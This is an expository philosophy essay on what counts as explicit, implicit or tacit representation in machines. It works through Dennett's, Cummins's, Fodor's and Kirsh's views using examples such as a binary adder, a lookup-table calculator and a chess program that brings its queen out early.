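# Explicit and Implicit Representation: What Counts as a Belief Inside a Machine

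## Tokens, users and three ways of holding information

People often say that machines believe things. A chess player says the program thinks it should bring its queen out early, and a driver complains that the satnav believes the bridge is still open. Such remarks are easy to understand and often help predict what the machine will do next, but they leave open what has to be going on inside the machine for them to be true. One view is that some physical part of the machine must carry what is believed, roughly as a page carries a sentence, and some other part must read it and act on it. Another view is that the machine only has to behave in the right way, and nothing inside it needs to correspond to the belief.

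The question of what counts as a belief comes from the philosophy of mind, where it was first asked about people. In the philosophers' sense, to believe something is to take it to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) points out, and we can think about only a few at once. We believe that we have heads, or that a coffee mug is on the desk, without dwelling on it. Philosophers discussed machines mainly as test cases. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, recall that the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on theories that made belief a matter of dispositions, or only in a borrowed sense. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, challenge that assumption because their inner workings may be rich enough to satisfy more demanding theories too.

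### A note on a fridge

Suppose Ana finishes the milk, writes "no milk" on a slip of paper and sticks it to the fridge door. Her flatmate Ben reads it that evening and goes out to buy a carton.

The slip with its ink marks is a token, the particular physical item that carries a content (some authors call it a vehicle). The content is what the token represents as being so, namely that there is no milk. Ben is the user, or in some texts the consumer, because he takes in the token and acts according to its content. Different tokens can carry the same content, so Ana could have sent Ben a text message in Spanish instead. A token may also have properties that its content lacks, such as the yellow color of a slip.

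To have content is to be about something. Most things, such as icebergs, are not about anything, but a belief can be about icebergs, as Dennett and Haugeland note in *Intentionality*. Something with content can also be wrong. If Ana overlooked a carton of milk behind the orange juice, her note is false, but it still means that there is no milk. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists allowing for it among the widely agreed constraints on any theory of representation.

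Suppose a puddle forms under the fridge whenever the power fails. The puddle tracks power cuts, in the sense that it varies reliably with them. But if Ben spills a glass of water on the same spot, we wouldn't say the puddle is mistaken. The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a deliberately crude theory, on which a token means whatever causes it. A red wall, and a white wall under a hidden red lamp, can cause the same state in an observer. On this theory the state means "a red wall, or a white one under red light", which is true in both cases, so the observer is never wrong. A theory of representation therefore has to add something to tracking to explain how a state can be false.

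Representation seems to require a user, in addition to correlation or resemblance. The rings in a tree trunk track the tree's age, and a forester can read them, but nothing in the tree does. Resemblance isn't enough by itself either. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, imagines a city dweller who trims his hedge so that it exactly blocks out the skyline. The hedge now has the skyline's shape, but it is plausibly a map only once somebody uses it as one, say to pick out the tallest building to visit.

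The fridge note is misleading in one respect, because Ben is a whole person who understands English. If the user inside a machine had to understand its tokens as Ben does, it would need beliefs of its own, and the explanation would be circular. So the user has to be a much simpler mechanism that takes in the token and has effects that suit its content.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982–83), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways a system can hold information. He thought cognitive science had paid too much attention to one of them, explicit representation, because that is the kind programmers deal with when they write programs.

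His definition of it, quoted in *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000), is fairly demanding. There must be a physically structured object "in the functionally relevant place in the system". The object must consist of elements that have an interpretation, as words do, and the system must include a mechanism for reading it. If Ana leaves the note in her coat pocket, it fails the first condition because it is in the wrong place. A coffee stain on the fridge door fails the second because it has no interpretation, and a note in Finnish fails the third because nobody in this flat can read it. A computer file that no program ever opens fails for much the same reason as the note in the pocket.

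In Dennett's sense, a system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that stores two tokens, "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears". The system implicitly represents a third content, that Eeyore has ears, even if the matter has never come up.

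But a handful of axioms implies infinitely many theorems, most of which no system will ever derive, and it is hard to see how an underived theorem could affect what a system does. Chandler raises this objection against Dennett. In one of Dennett's examples, four people hold different pieces of information, each of which implies the same proposition about a murder in Trafalgar Square, and all four would give the same answer if asked about it. Chandler replies that they would do so only because each of them can work out the proposition when asked, which makes it explicit. The objection looks sound, and implicit content seems to explain behaviour only to the extent that the system can derive it.

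Tacit representation is unlike the other two kinds. Dennett introduced it by asking whether a pocket calculator represents the truths of arithmetic and, if so, in which of the three ways.

It helps to see how a simple electronic adder gets from 2 and 2 to 4. The adder holds numbers in binary, as patterns of high and low voltage, so that 2 is 10 (high, low) and 4 is 100. These patterns are tokens. On the standard account of such a device, which Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes, a state carries a content when a mapping assigns one to it, and here the mapping runs from voltage patterns to numbers. The circuit works through the columns from right to left. In each column it takes in two digits, *a* and *b*, and any carry *c* from the column before. It puts out the digit *s* = *a* + *b* + *c* (mod 2), which is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. It also passes a carry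 to the left when at least two of them are 1. For 10 + 10 the steps are:

| Column | *a*, *b*, *c* | Digit out | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 100, which is 4.

The circuit's only tokens are those of the question, the answer and interim results such as the carry. It never reads a token with the content that 2 + 2 = 4, or that the order of the numbers makes no difference. Dennett, quoted by Spitzer, says the calculator has "the dispositional competence to produce explicit answers to explicit questions". The calculator doesn't hold the laws of arithmetic implicitly either, since it stores no axioms from which they could follow. Engineers who knew the laws designed the circuit to conform to them. The calculator follows an executed rule, which is one that a system follows because of how it is built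 or programmed, rather than one that it stores and consults.

People follow executed rules too. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* quotes a rule that a cyclist stays upright by turning the handlebars so that the curvature of the bicycle's path is proportional to the angle of unbalance divided by the square of the speed. Every competent cyclist conforms to this rule, though hardly any could state it.

A calculator could instead work from a lookup table. For single-digit addition, it needs a hundred entries, one for each pair of digits. When someone enters 2 + 2, the machine goes to the matching cell, finds a 4 and displays it. Spitzer counts these entries as explicit representations because of how the machine uses them. The cell is a token with the content that 2 and 2 make 4, and the lookup process is its user. The method is very wasteful for larger numbers, since a table covering every pair of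 numbers up to eight digits long would need 10<sup>16</sup> entries, but within its range it gives the same answers as the adder.

Nobody could tell the two machines apart by pressing their keys while both work properly, but they would fail differently. If someone put a 5 in the table machine's cell for 2 and 2, it would get only that sum wrong, because it would now contain a false statement about it. If the adder's carry mechanism broke, it would go wrong on every sum that requires carrying, but nobody could open the case and point to a false statement that caused the errors.

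Even the table machine relies on an ability it does not store, because it has to find the right cell. A designer could store an instruction for finding cells, but the machine would then need a way to carry out that instruction, and storing this too would only raise the same problem again. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, notes that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defend the view that thinking is the manipulation of inner symbols, accept that at some level the processes must be hardwired. An old version of this regress appears in a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise keeps asking Achilles to write down the rule that licenses his last inference. John McCarthy (1988), a founder of AI who was otherwise quite optimistic about explicit rules, suggested in notes on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* that Achilles should have answered that he reasons as he does because "that's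 the way I'm built".

It is less clear whether tacit competence counts as representation. Spitzer argues that it does, using a test from the philosopher Fred Dretske: a representation carries information about something and has the function of carrying it. On this argument, the adder's circuitry carries information about how to add, and its designers gave it that function. The argument relies on an everyday sense of "information" that Spitzer admits is vague. Dennett conceded, in a line Chandler quotes, that "tacit" had so far received only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition", one that works by pointing at examples. Conforming to a law cannot be enough for tacit representation, or the planets would tacitly represent Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Chandler replies that the planets have no function that depends on the truth of those laws, whereas a calculator's function is to give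 correct sums. This rules out the planets, but the adder still contains nothing that states a law of arithmetic, truly or falsely.

"Explicit" here does not mean conscious. Steiner argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for sorting representations into these styles, and points to the visual system, which processes a great deal of information that can never become conscious. The digits in a calculator are explicit, but nobody supposes the calculator is aware of them. Other writers use these words differently, which can cause confusion. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that social psychologists use "implicit belief" for attitudes, often racist or sexist ones, that conflict with what a person consciously endorses. A person might well store such an attitude in an explicit token. Many philosophers use "tacit belief" to mean something close to Dennett's implicit style, such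 as your belief, before you read this sentence, that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States.

### Being true and being made true by something inside

Someone who says that a calculator knows that 2 and 2 make 4 might be making the weak claim that this description is true of the calculator, or the strong claim that some identifiable state inside the calculator makes that description true. Ryder bases two notions of representation on this difference.

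On the minimal notion, which Ryder also calls purely semantic, anything with content is a representation. If John really judges that the sun is bright, he has a mental representation, because his judgement can be true or false. Hardly anyone denies that there are mental representations in this sense. The thin notion also requires that an identifiable state or object in John, perhaps a repeatable state of his neurons, make it true that he judges the sun to be bright.

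Some well-known theories satisfy the minimal notion but not the thin one. Gilbert Ryle, Dennett's teacher, held that statements about a person's beliefs are true because of what the person would do in various circumstances. Dennett holds that patterns of behaviour make them true. Ryder illustrates this with a Labrador that hears its owner say "Walkies!" and runs to fetch the leash. The dog believes it is about to go for a walk. In principle, a different internal condition could cause it to fetch the leash each time, and on Dennett's theory the statement about its belief would still be true.

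The table machine passes the thin test for 2 + 2 = 4, since one can point to the cell. The adder is harder to classify. Its circuit is identifiable, but the same circuit produces every sum, and no part of it corresponds specifically to 2 + 2 = 4. Ryder leaves a similar question open for the chess program, whose tendency to move its queen early comes from no particular line of its code. Dennett's explicit style also requires the state to be a token that some part of the system reads. So one can grant that a statement of belief is true, and even that something inside the system makes it true, and still deny that the system represents the content explicitly.

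### Three views of belief

Philosophers disagree about how much of this a belief requires. Representationalists about belief hold that believing something requires a stored token with that content, or with content from which it readily follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this view with an imaginary robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that water's chemical formula is H<sub>2</sub>O, and retrieves it when asked what water is made of.

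According to dispositionalism about belief, to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and, on some versions, feel as if it were true. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer. Whatever is going on inside his head, he seems to believe that tax returns are normally due on 15 April.

Interpretationism about belief is the view that a system has whatever beliefs the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. In Dennett's version, which McCarthy copied into his notes, the best interpretation is the one that best predicts that behaviour.

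Suppose two machines, much more complex than a calculator and so more plausible candidates for belief, behave alike in every circumstance but differ inside as the adder differs from the table. An interpretationist, or a dispositionalist who looks only at behaviour, would have to attribute the same beliefs to both. A representationalist could attribute a belief to one and not the other.

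## A chess program that brings its queen out early

The designer of a chess program complained to Dennett that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." Dennett (1978), in *A Cure for the Common Code?*, agreed that this was useful to know. The queen is the strongest piece, but bringing it out in the first few moves is usually a mistake, because the opponent can develop weaker pieces with moves that also attack it. An opponent who believed the designer could plan to chase the queen around the board. But Dennett wrote that although the program had many levels of explicit representation, it had no token anywhere that meant "I should get my queen out early" or anything close to it.

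Dennett was discussing *The Language of Thought* (1975), in which Jerry Fodor argued that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to an inner sentence with that content. Dennett called the program's tendency to bring its queen out early an "emergent" property, in an innocent sense, of the processes the engineers had built. He saw no reason to expect talk of human beliefs to match inner processes any more directly.

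The example counts against Fodor only if the program lacks the token and the remark reports a belief. The philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) took up both points in *Inexplicit Information*. He agreed that people often usefully describe systems by contents that no token in them carries. But he thought Dennett had neglected to ask how such a description relates to what the system does represent, and the answer depends on how the program works.

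### The dull case

A program's text can be a poor guide to what the machine represents while running. Cummins imagines a chess player called CHESS, whose program has a rule to construct the goal of deploying its currently highest-rated piece whenever some circumstance C occurs. The rule doesn't refer to the queen. But if C regularly occurs early in the game, when the queen is rated highest, CHESS will write the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN into its memory and act on it. The running machine then contains a token of that goal, which a search of the program's text alone would miss.

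Cummins suspects that the real program was like this, since programmers easily produce such effects by accident. If so, the case is uninteresting and poses no problem for Fodor. To keep it interesting, Cummins stipulates that CHESS never constructs or uses a token with that content. He also sets aside the reading on which CHESS merely behaves as if it had the goal. He wants to know whether the information could be in the system, and help explain its play, without a symbol carrying it. He calls this inexplicit information and allows that it may be false, as advice to bring the queen out early usually is.

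### The order of the steps

Suppose a programmer writes a system that finds faults in circuits. It checks the power supply first, and goes on to the capacitors, which store charge, only if the supply is working. When the system reaches the instruction CHECK THE CAPACITORS, it therefore has the information that the power supply is OK, though it may have no token in memory with that content. Programmers routinely rely on this. Cummins calls such information control-implicit, after the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its instructions.

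In his example, CHESS goes through its pieces from the least valuable to the most valuable, and considers a more valuable piece only when no lesser one has an acceptable move. It still brings its queen out early, even though this order seems to guard against that. The designer wrote the test for an acceptable move mainly for the middle and end of the game, and the test favors aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive enough to pass, so the search runs through the lesser pieces and reaches the queen.

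Under a made-up test, the queen could come out as early as the second move. Suppose a move is acceptable only if the piece that makes it then attacks at least two enemy pieces, counting pawns. Each side has begun by pushing the pawn in front of its king two squares, and CHESS is playing White. No move by a pawn, knight or bishop attacks more than one black piece, and the rooks can't move yet. The queen can attack three black pawns from the square h5, on the edge of the board, so CHESS moves it there. Black defends the pawn in the centre with a knight, and a move later can advance another pawn to attack the queen.

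CHESS has a token for the particular move it is about to make, but none for the policy of making such moves early. It turns to the queen much too soon, which amounts to assuming that nothing less would be aggressive enough. Cummins thinks this case comes close to what Dennett described.

### Directions, parked cars and opponents

Some information is only partly inside the system. Cummins could write you directions from your house to his using only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. The directions never mention his address, and you couldn't deduce it from them even if you added your own address. If he also wrote directions from your house to Paul's, you might not be able to tell from the two sheets whether he and Paul live in the same place. You would have to follow both sets through the streets or trace them on a good map. But if his directions took you to the bus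 depot, you could fairly complain that he had given you the wrong information. Cummins calls the location of his house domain-implicit in the directions, because the directions determine it only in combination with the terrain.

In chess, the opponents can act as the terrain. Suppose CHESS uses rather poor tactics to gain control of the centre. Good opponents frustrate them, and very good ones create a position in which CHESS can protect its knights only by moving its queen. Since good opponents tend to answer the same play in similar ways, the queen comes out early in game after game. Cummins compares this to directions that use parked cars as landmarks. The directions usually work, because most of the neighbours are home by evening and park in front of their houses, but they occasionally lead to the deli instead.

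He thinks the designer's remark would be misleading here. Neither the programmer nor the machine has any view about the queen, and if anyone has the goal of drawing it out, the opponent does. The flaw is still in the program, just as the location of his house is in the directions. This seems right, and it could be tested by having the program play beginners, who wouldn't know how to threaten the knights. Against them, it should mostly stop bringing its queen out early.

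### Representing a rule and executing it

A programmer could also write the line IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN. Cummins argues that this isn't the best case for saying that CHESS believes it should deploy its queen early, even though the line states the advice almost word for word. To support this, he first describes another imaginary system, FIXIT, which diagnoses broken appliances.

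FIXIT might contain the kind of statement most of us rely on, that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in. It would then have to reason from the goal of starting the toaster to the step of checking the plug. Or it might contain the kind of rule an expert uses: if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in. A system with this rule could skip that reasoning, so it would probably be faster, and it would make different mistakes. Computer scientists used to describe the statement and the rule as the same knowledge in two formats, but Cummins thinks the two systems know different things, because the one with the rule already knows what to do while the other has to infer it.

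If FIXIT holds the expert's rule in memory and looks it up, Cummins accepts that FIXIT knows the rule. But if the rule is an instruction in the program that FIXIT runs, it is an executed rule, and FIXIT conforms to it without representing it. Although we don't say that a rubber band knows how to stretch, it conforms in much the same way to the rule IF PULLED THEN STRETCH.

CHESS is like the rubber band with respect to the line about the queen. Unlike the rubber band, though, it has other instructions that make it build tokens representing where the pieces stand and that the game is still in its early stages. The line about the queen operates on those tokens.

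An obvious objection is that if CHESS runs on an ordinary computer, its program may well be a file on a disk. Anyone can open the file and find the line about the queen, and some mechanism in the computer reads that line. This seems very close to Dennett's own definition of explicit representation.

The reply depends on which system reads the file. On such a computer, a separate program, the interpreter, reads the file as data and makes the hardware carry out the instructions. CHESS takes in positions and puts out moves, and it never looks up the line about the queen or draws a conclusion from it. Engineers could also build CHESS as a fixed circuit with no file, and it would play the same moves.

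Treating the whole computer as the chess player, on the grounds that CHESS and the interpreter run on the same chip, does little to show that the line is a belief. The whole computer does store and read the line, but it reads it only as an order to carry out, never as a claim about chess that might be true or false.

Strong opponents watching a few games could not tell Cummins's machines apart, and the designer's remark would serve equally well for all of them. Someone who had to repair them would need to know more:

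| Source of the early queen | Token with that content? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that CHESS builds during play | Yes | Deleting the goal before CHESS acts on it |
| The order of the steps and the test for moves | No | Relaxing the test in the opening |
| The replies of good opponents | No | Better tactics, or weaker opponents |
| An executed rule | Only in a file for the interpreter, if at all | Removing the line |

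### What a belief about the queen would take

According to Cummins, a representation in a system must meet three main conditions to count as knowledge or belief. It must exist in the system while the system runs, the system must be able to use it as a premise in reasoning, and evidence must be able to count for or against it.

A version of CHESS that met these conditions might keep a list of statements about openings, including one that bringing the queen out early wins games. When planning a move, it could combine this statement with another, that its current opponent defends badly, and conclude that now is a good time to bring the queen out. It could also use the statement to advise a human player. If it recorded its results and lost forty of the fifty games in which its queen came out early, it would delete the statement. This program might play its first game exactly like the one that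 executes the queen rule, but by the fifty-first it would have changed its play, while the other would still be bringing its queen out early.

Plain CHESS, which executes its rule about the queen, has nothing of this kind. The belief that the queen should come out early, if anyone held it, belonged to the programmer who wrote the line. Although some would credit CHESS with procedural knowledge, or know-how, Cummins doesn't apply that term to the rules that make up a system's program, because the system can't reason with them or test them. He does accept it for a rule in memory, like the one FIXIT looks up.

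He does not rule out all beliefs in chess programs. In his view, CHESS's tokens for the position play something like the role of beliefs, because they exist at run time, feed into its calculations and, if CHESS can learn, are open to correction.

The condition about evidence is not clear-cut. A program might adjust the numbers in its move-scoring routine after every defeat, and so stop bringing its queen out early, without ever having had a token for the policy. Evidence would have changed its behaviour without revising any premise. Cummins's conditions rule out a belief here, but a dispositionalist could well allow one. The learned weights of a neural network raise the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

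### Fodor's reply

Fodor (1987), in *Psychosemantics*, accepted almost all of the example but denied that it damaged his theory. He agreed that the program operates on the principle of getting its queen out early, and that no token expresses this principle. He did not treat the principle as a belief the program could form but hasn't, like a theorem you have never thought about but would accept if shown the proof.

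He also argued that the program need not store even the more detailed rules from which its habit of bringing the queen out early emerges, because for any machine that follows an explicit program, there could be another with the same program built into its wiring. Every machine needs some built-in rules anyway, as the calculator with the lookup table did.

Fodor's theory does require a token for every thought that takes part in a mental process. His motto was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". If a thought leads to another thought or to an action, something in the system must carry its content. The rules for moving from one token to the next can be explicit, but they don't have to be. For the early queen, it therefore matters whether the machine ever consults the advice as a step in its operations. Fodor assumed that Dennett's program did not. The machine does calculate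 with board positions, so it needs tokens for them. In the made-up game above, CHESS could not have counted the pawns under attack from h5 without some token for the position after the queen's move. Fodor says the representational theory would be false of a machine that played chess without any tokens for positions.

Fodor saw that this might look like a way of discarding awkward cases. He compares his theory to the chemists' claim that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. The water in the Charles River contains a good deal else, but it is not a counterexample, because chemists have independent grounds for calling it impure. Fodor also needs independent grounds for setting aside the queen example. I think he has them in the case of a program, because an engineer can trace its operations and see whether any step consults the advice.

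The designer's remark predicts what the program will do about as well as many everyday remarks about people predict what they will do. Fodor has to say that the remark doesn't pick out a thought that causes the program's moves. It is much harder to check whether the same is true of remarks about people. If it were true of a large share of our ordinary belief reports, his theory might be right about its core cases and still leave out much of what we call belief.

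### Dennett's answer

*Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), by Dennett, challenges Fodor's general strategy, though it does not return to the queen. Dennett asked which camp Fodor would put someone in if they accepted that there are inner states that have content and cause behaviour, but thought these states were too unlike beliefs to vindicate our everyday talk of belief. The chess program illustrates the worry. Its tokens for positions have content and cause its moves, but the designer's remark wasn't about any of them. Showing that the program computes with tokens is therefore not enough to show that belief reports describe those tokens.

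Dennett was willing to let psychologists try Fodor's theory first. He observed that biologists had learned a great deal by treating genes as discrete items in a language of inheritance, even if the molecular details later fit that picture badly. Psychologists could likewise start by looking for beliefs as discrete inner states, and back away from that approach if they had to.

Dennett and Fodor also disagree about what belief reports are for. In the essay with the chess program, Dennett imagines Mary and a robot, Ruth, whose inner processes model Mary's perfectly. A second robot, Sally, has a program equivalent to Ruth's that computes differently. If Mary believes something, he says, then so do Ruth and Sally, because the same belief reports predict the actions of all three. Sally may answer more slowly or make different slips, but belief reports aren't meant to predict those. On this view,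 the designer's remark about the rival program could be true even if the designer didn't know how that program worked.

Dennett (1993), while answering Fodor and Ernest Lepore in *Back from the Drawing Board*, discussed a chess player with a similar weakness. The player keeps falling for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Dennett suggested that the player has a bias in pruning the search and discards some lines of play too soon. He counted this as a design-level explanation, meaning one about how the system works. It requires no false belief about knights. But the early queen could easily have the same kind of cause, as it does in Cummins's program with the aggressive scoring. If so, it is unclear why we should attribute a belief to explain the early queen but not the forks.

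Another case in that essay makes the remark about the queen look even weaker. Dennett imagines installing in someone's head a disposition to assert that snow is white, without any of the usual beliefs about snow. This person can't tell snow from bubble gum, and Dennett denies that they believe snow is white. A single line about the queen, in a program that can only obey it, seems to be in a similar position. Dennett would object that the line lacks related beliefs, and Cummins would object that CHESS can't reason with it, but in practice these objections are similar.

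Chandler points out that Dennett still has to show Fodor how a belief report can explain behaviour without naming an inner cause. He suggests that it can do so by giving the behaviour's function, and he reads the early queen as a tacit desire, so that the program wants its queen out because that is what its behaviour is for. This works for the version in which a programmer deliberately wrote the queen rule, but not for the version with aggressive scoring, where the early queen is an unwanted side effect, or the version with poor tactics, where it mainly helps the opponent.

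The anecdote shows that describing a machine as believing something can be informative even when the machine has no token for that belief. It is not an example of a believer without any tokens, because the program works out every move from tokens for the board. It is also very little evidence for Dennett's further suggestion that human beliefs are related to inner processes in the same loose way, since that depends on how people work and the anecdote is about one chess program.

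## The number five written three ways: explicitness as ease of reading

A chess program with a token for every piece on the board has, in one sense, all the information it needs to work out whether White can force a win, because the position and the rules determine the answer. But the program might have to search billions of continuations to find that answer, and it will usually have to move long before it finishes. Dennett's definition of explicit representation requires a token in the right place and a mechanism that reads it, but doesn't limit how much work the reading takes.

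The cognitive scientist David Kirsh thought that how explicit information is depends on how much work it takes to extract. His paper *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) begins with the cube root of 125. Working out the answer takes a person from a description that isn't explicitly about 5 to one that is. He later made the same point with larger roots. The numeral "5", the fifth root of 3125 and the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 all denote the number five, but a reader needs to do very different amounts of work to get the number from each.

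Anyone who knows the numerals can read "5" at a glance. To find the fifth root of 3125 by trial, a reader could multiply together five 2s, then five 3s, and so on until the product is 3125. The reader would reach 5 after 16 multiplications. The same method takes 64 multiplications for the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125, which is also 5, and many of them involve long numbers.

Kirsh proposed that the less computation a given system needs to extract a piece of information from a representation, the more explicitly the representation encodes it. By this definition, "the fifth root of 3125" encodes five less explicitly than the numeral 5 does, and writing five as a seventeenth root is less explicit still.

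### Finding the hottest day

Computer scientists measure the efficiency of a computation by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A process runs in constant time if the number of steps doesn't grow. Kirsh (2003), in *Implicit and Explicit Representation*, counts information as explicit if a constant-time process extracts it, or if the system can access it quickly without using much of the rest of its machinery.

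Suppose a program stores *n* daily temperatures, each with its date, in the order they were recorded. To find the hottest day, it compares the first entry with the second, keeps the higher one, compares that with the third, and continues to the end. This takes *n* − 1 comparisons, or 364 for an ordinary year and about 36,500 for a century. A second program stores the same entries sorted from coldest to hottest, so it only has to read the last one, which takes one step however long the list is.

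By the constant-time test, the hottest day is explicit in the sorted list and implicit in the other. But the first program can go straight to the entry for 3 March by counting days from the start, while the second may have to search its whole list. Each list therefore makes explicit something that the other leaves implicit, although they contain the same information. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon made a similar point in their work on why diagrams help scientists solve problems. As Waszek (2024) recounts in *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?*, they held that two representations can carry the same information and still differ in how well they suit a particular kind of processing.

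The second program can stop after one step only because its programmer wrote it for sorted lists. Given the same sorted list, the first program would still make all 364 comparisons before returning the last entry. So the hottest day is explicit in that list for the second program but implicit for the first. How explicit a root is also depends on the reader. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 can recall the answer, and someone who notices that 762,939,453,125 ends in 5 can skip 2, 3 and 4, because only numbers ending in 5 have powers that end in 5.

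On this view, explicitness is relative to a user and comes in degrees. If Ana leaves her note about the milk in Finnish, Ben could work it out in ten minutes with a dictionary, whereas a Finnish flatmate would understand it immediately. The note meets Dennett's conditions if Ben has the dictionary, but it is still not very explicit for him.

The constant-time test is a rather awkward way to separate explicit from implicit representation. It applies to a method that handles inputs of different sizes, but a single expression such as the fifth root of 3125 has only one size. A constant-time process might also take a million steps every time. This may be why Kirsh also mentions speed and how much of the system must be involved, but these are matters of degree and have no natural cut-off.

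### When the cost is too high

At the far end of the scale, Kirsh says, information may take so much work to recover that no process in the system can reliably use it. He thinks it is then better to say that the system doesn't represent it at all, even implicitly. This makes Chandler's complaint about theorems that nobody will ever derive more precise. A theorem one easy step from the axioms is almost explicit, but the system doesn't represent a theorem that it would need longer than its lifetime to derive.

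Kirsh applies this to vision. A module that works out an object's three-dimensional shape from two images may use a method that succeeds only if surfaces change smoothly. To judge how reliable the module is, an engineer must find out how often surfaces change smoothly. But if the module has no way of representing smoothness, it can't recover the assumption its method depends on. Kirsh calls smoothness a success condition of the method and denies that the module represents it.

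The pocket calculator's adder seems to be in the same position. Its circuit gives correct sums because the order of the numbers doesn't affect the total, but the adder has no process that could extract this law from its wiring. Spitzer counted such built-in competence as representation, but by Kirsh's measure the adder doesn't represent the law, even though the engineers know it.

### Hadley's reply

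Kirsh argued that "explicit" needed a new definition because our intuitions about it conflict. One of his examples is the sentence "Police police police police police", which means that police who are policed by other police also police police. The sentence is grammatical and, according to Kirsh, unambiguous, so it seems to state its meaning explicitly. Yet few people can recover that meaning, because they have to work out whether each "police" is a noun or a verb, so it is also tempting to call the meaning implicit.

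Robert Hadley (1995), in *The 'explicit-implicit' distinction*, replied that Kirsh had not shown our ordinary use of these words to be seriously confused or inconsistent. He found the constant-time criterion far too strict, since it would exclude virtually every sentence of a natural language. Longer sentences generally take longer to understand, so even "There is no milk in the fridge, but there is some in the cellar" would fail it. Hadley offered definitions meant to preserve our firm intuitions about straightforward cases, and he wanted to keep the distinction usable in the debate over whether people store beliefs and rules as symbols or in the connections of a neural network.

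Hadley seems to be right about ordinary usage. We can say without contradiction that a contract states a penalty explicitly in a clause that hardly anyone understands. What a text states is different from how easily a reader can take it in, and the police sentence is explicit but hard to read. Kirsh's measure is still useful, because the difficulty of reading a clause helps to explain why a penalty that the signatory can't extract from it won't affect what they do.

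### Something has to be there to read

The adder and the table machine both produce the answer to 2 plus 2 almost at once, but only the table machine has a token for that sum. If ease of producing an answer were enough for explicitness, the adder would also explicitly represent that 2 and 2 make 4. Explicit representation therefore still requires a token, however easily a machine can produce the answer.

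Steiner reports that Kirsh began from four features of written words. Written words have a definite place, they keep their meaning when moved, their meaning is determinate, and people who know the language can access it directly. The philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin doubted that representations in the brain have the first three features, since a memory may be spread over many connections that also store other memories. They defined explicitness by access alone, and Clark added that the system should be able to use the information in various ways. Steiner reads Kirsh as still requiring a distinct physical token in addition to access.

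One of Steiner's objections to the access view is that it confuses information a system could retrieve with information it is using now. You could probably have said a minute ago that 7 times 8 is 56, but your brain was in a different state then than it is as you recall the fact. Even if the fact was stored only in the strengths of connections between neurons, Clark's definition could count it as explicit because you can retrieve it so easily.

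Steiner also objects that the view excludes information that only a specialised part of the brain, such as an early stage of vision, can use. This is a problem for Clark's demand for varied uses. It is less of a problem for Kirsh, who could say that the information is explicit for the visual process that reads it and inaccessible to everything else.

In Steiner's own definition, a system explicitly represents a content at a given time if it contains, at that time, a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure doesn't need sharp boundaries. A neuron can take part in several such structures at once, as long as no two consist of exactly the same active neurons. Contents stored together in one set of connection strengths are not explicitly represented, because none has its own structure. Steiner adds that they can still affect what the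 system does, which contradicts Fodor's motto about intentional causation.

This definition leaves out how hard the information is to read, so it would count the police sentence and the seventeenth root as fully explicit. Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, tried to keep both ideas, with three conditions for explicit information that preserve a structural requirement but treat explicitness as a matter of degree. Combining the two ideas looks like the best option. The token requirement separates the table machine from the adder, and ease of reading separates the two temperature lists, which Steiner's definition doesn't do. Anyone using the combination must also specify who or what the information has to be easy to read for. Researchers who train a small classifier, or probe, to read information off a neural network's activity learn that the information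 is easy for the probe to read, but the network itself may never read it.

### Being able to say what you know

Psychologists often use "explicit knowledge" in another sense, to mean what a person can bring to mind and put into words. In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) quote Arthur Reber's definition of implicit learning as learning that happens largely without conscious attempts to learn or explicit knowledge of what one has learned.

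Reber studied implicit knowledge with artificial grammars, small sets of made-up rules for stringing letters together. A grammar might require one or more *a*'s, then one or more *b*'s, then a single *a*, so that *aaba* is legal and *abaa* isn't. In one version of the experiment, participants saw a mix of random strings and strings that followed a grammar. They sorted them into legal and illegal, learned whether they were right, and then judged new ones. Some could report a rule that matched their answers, and the experimenters credited them with explicit knowledge. Others sorted the strings consistently but could report no rule, or reported one that didn't fit their answers. The experimenters concluded that these participants had implicit knowledge of some principle.

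Shanks and St. John (1996) dispute that conclusion in *Implicit learning: What does it all mean?* After a long exchange with critics, they maintained that there is almost no evidence of learning outside awareness. A participant who can't state the grammar might, for instance, be relying on a few familiar pairs of letters, and might be able to name them if the experimenter asked about pairs instead of rules.

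Even if the participants really can't report what they have learned, the experiment doesn't show how their brains store it. Their brains could have a token for each permitted pair of letters, like the table machine, or produce correct responses without such tokens, like the adder.

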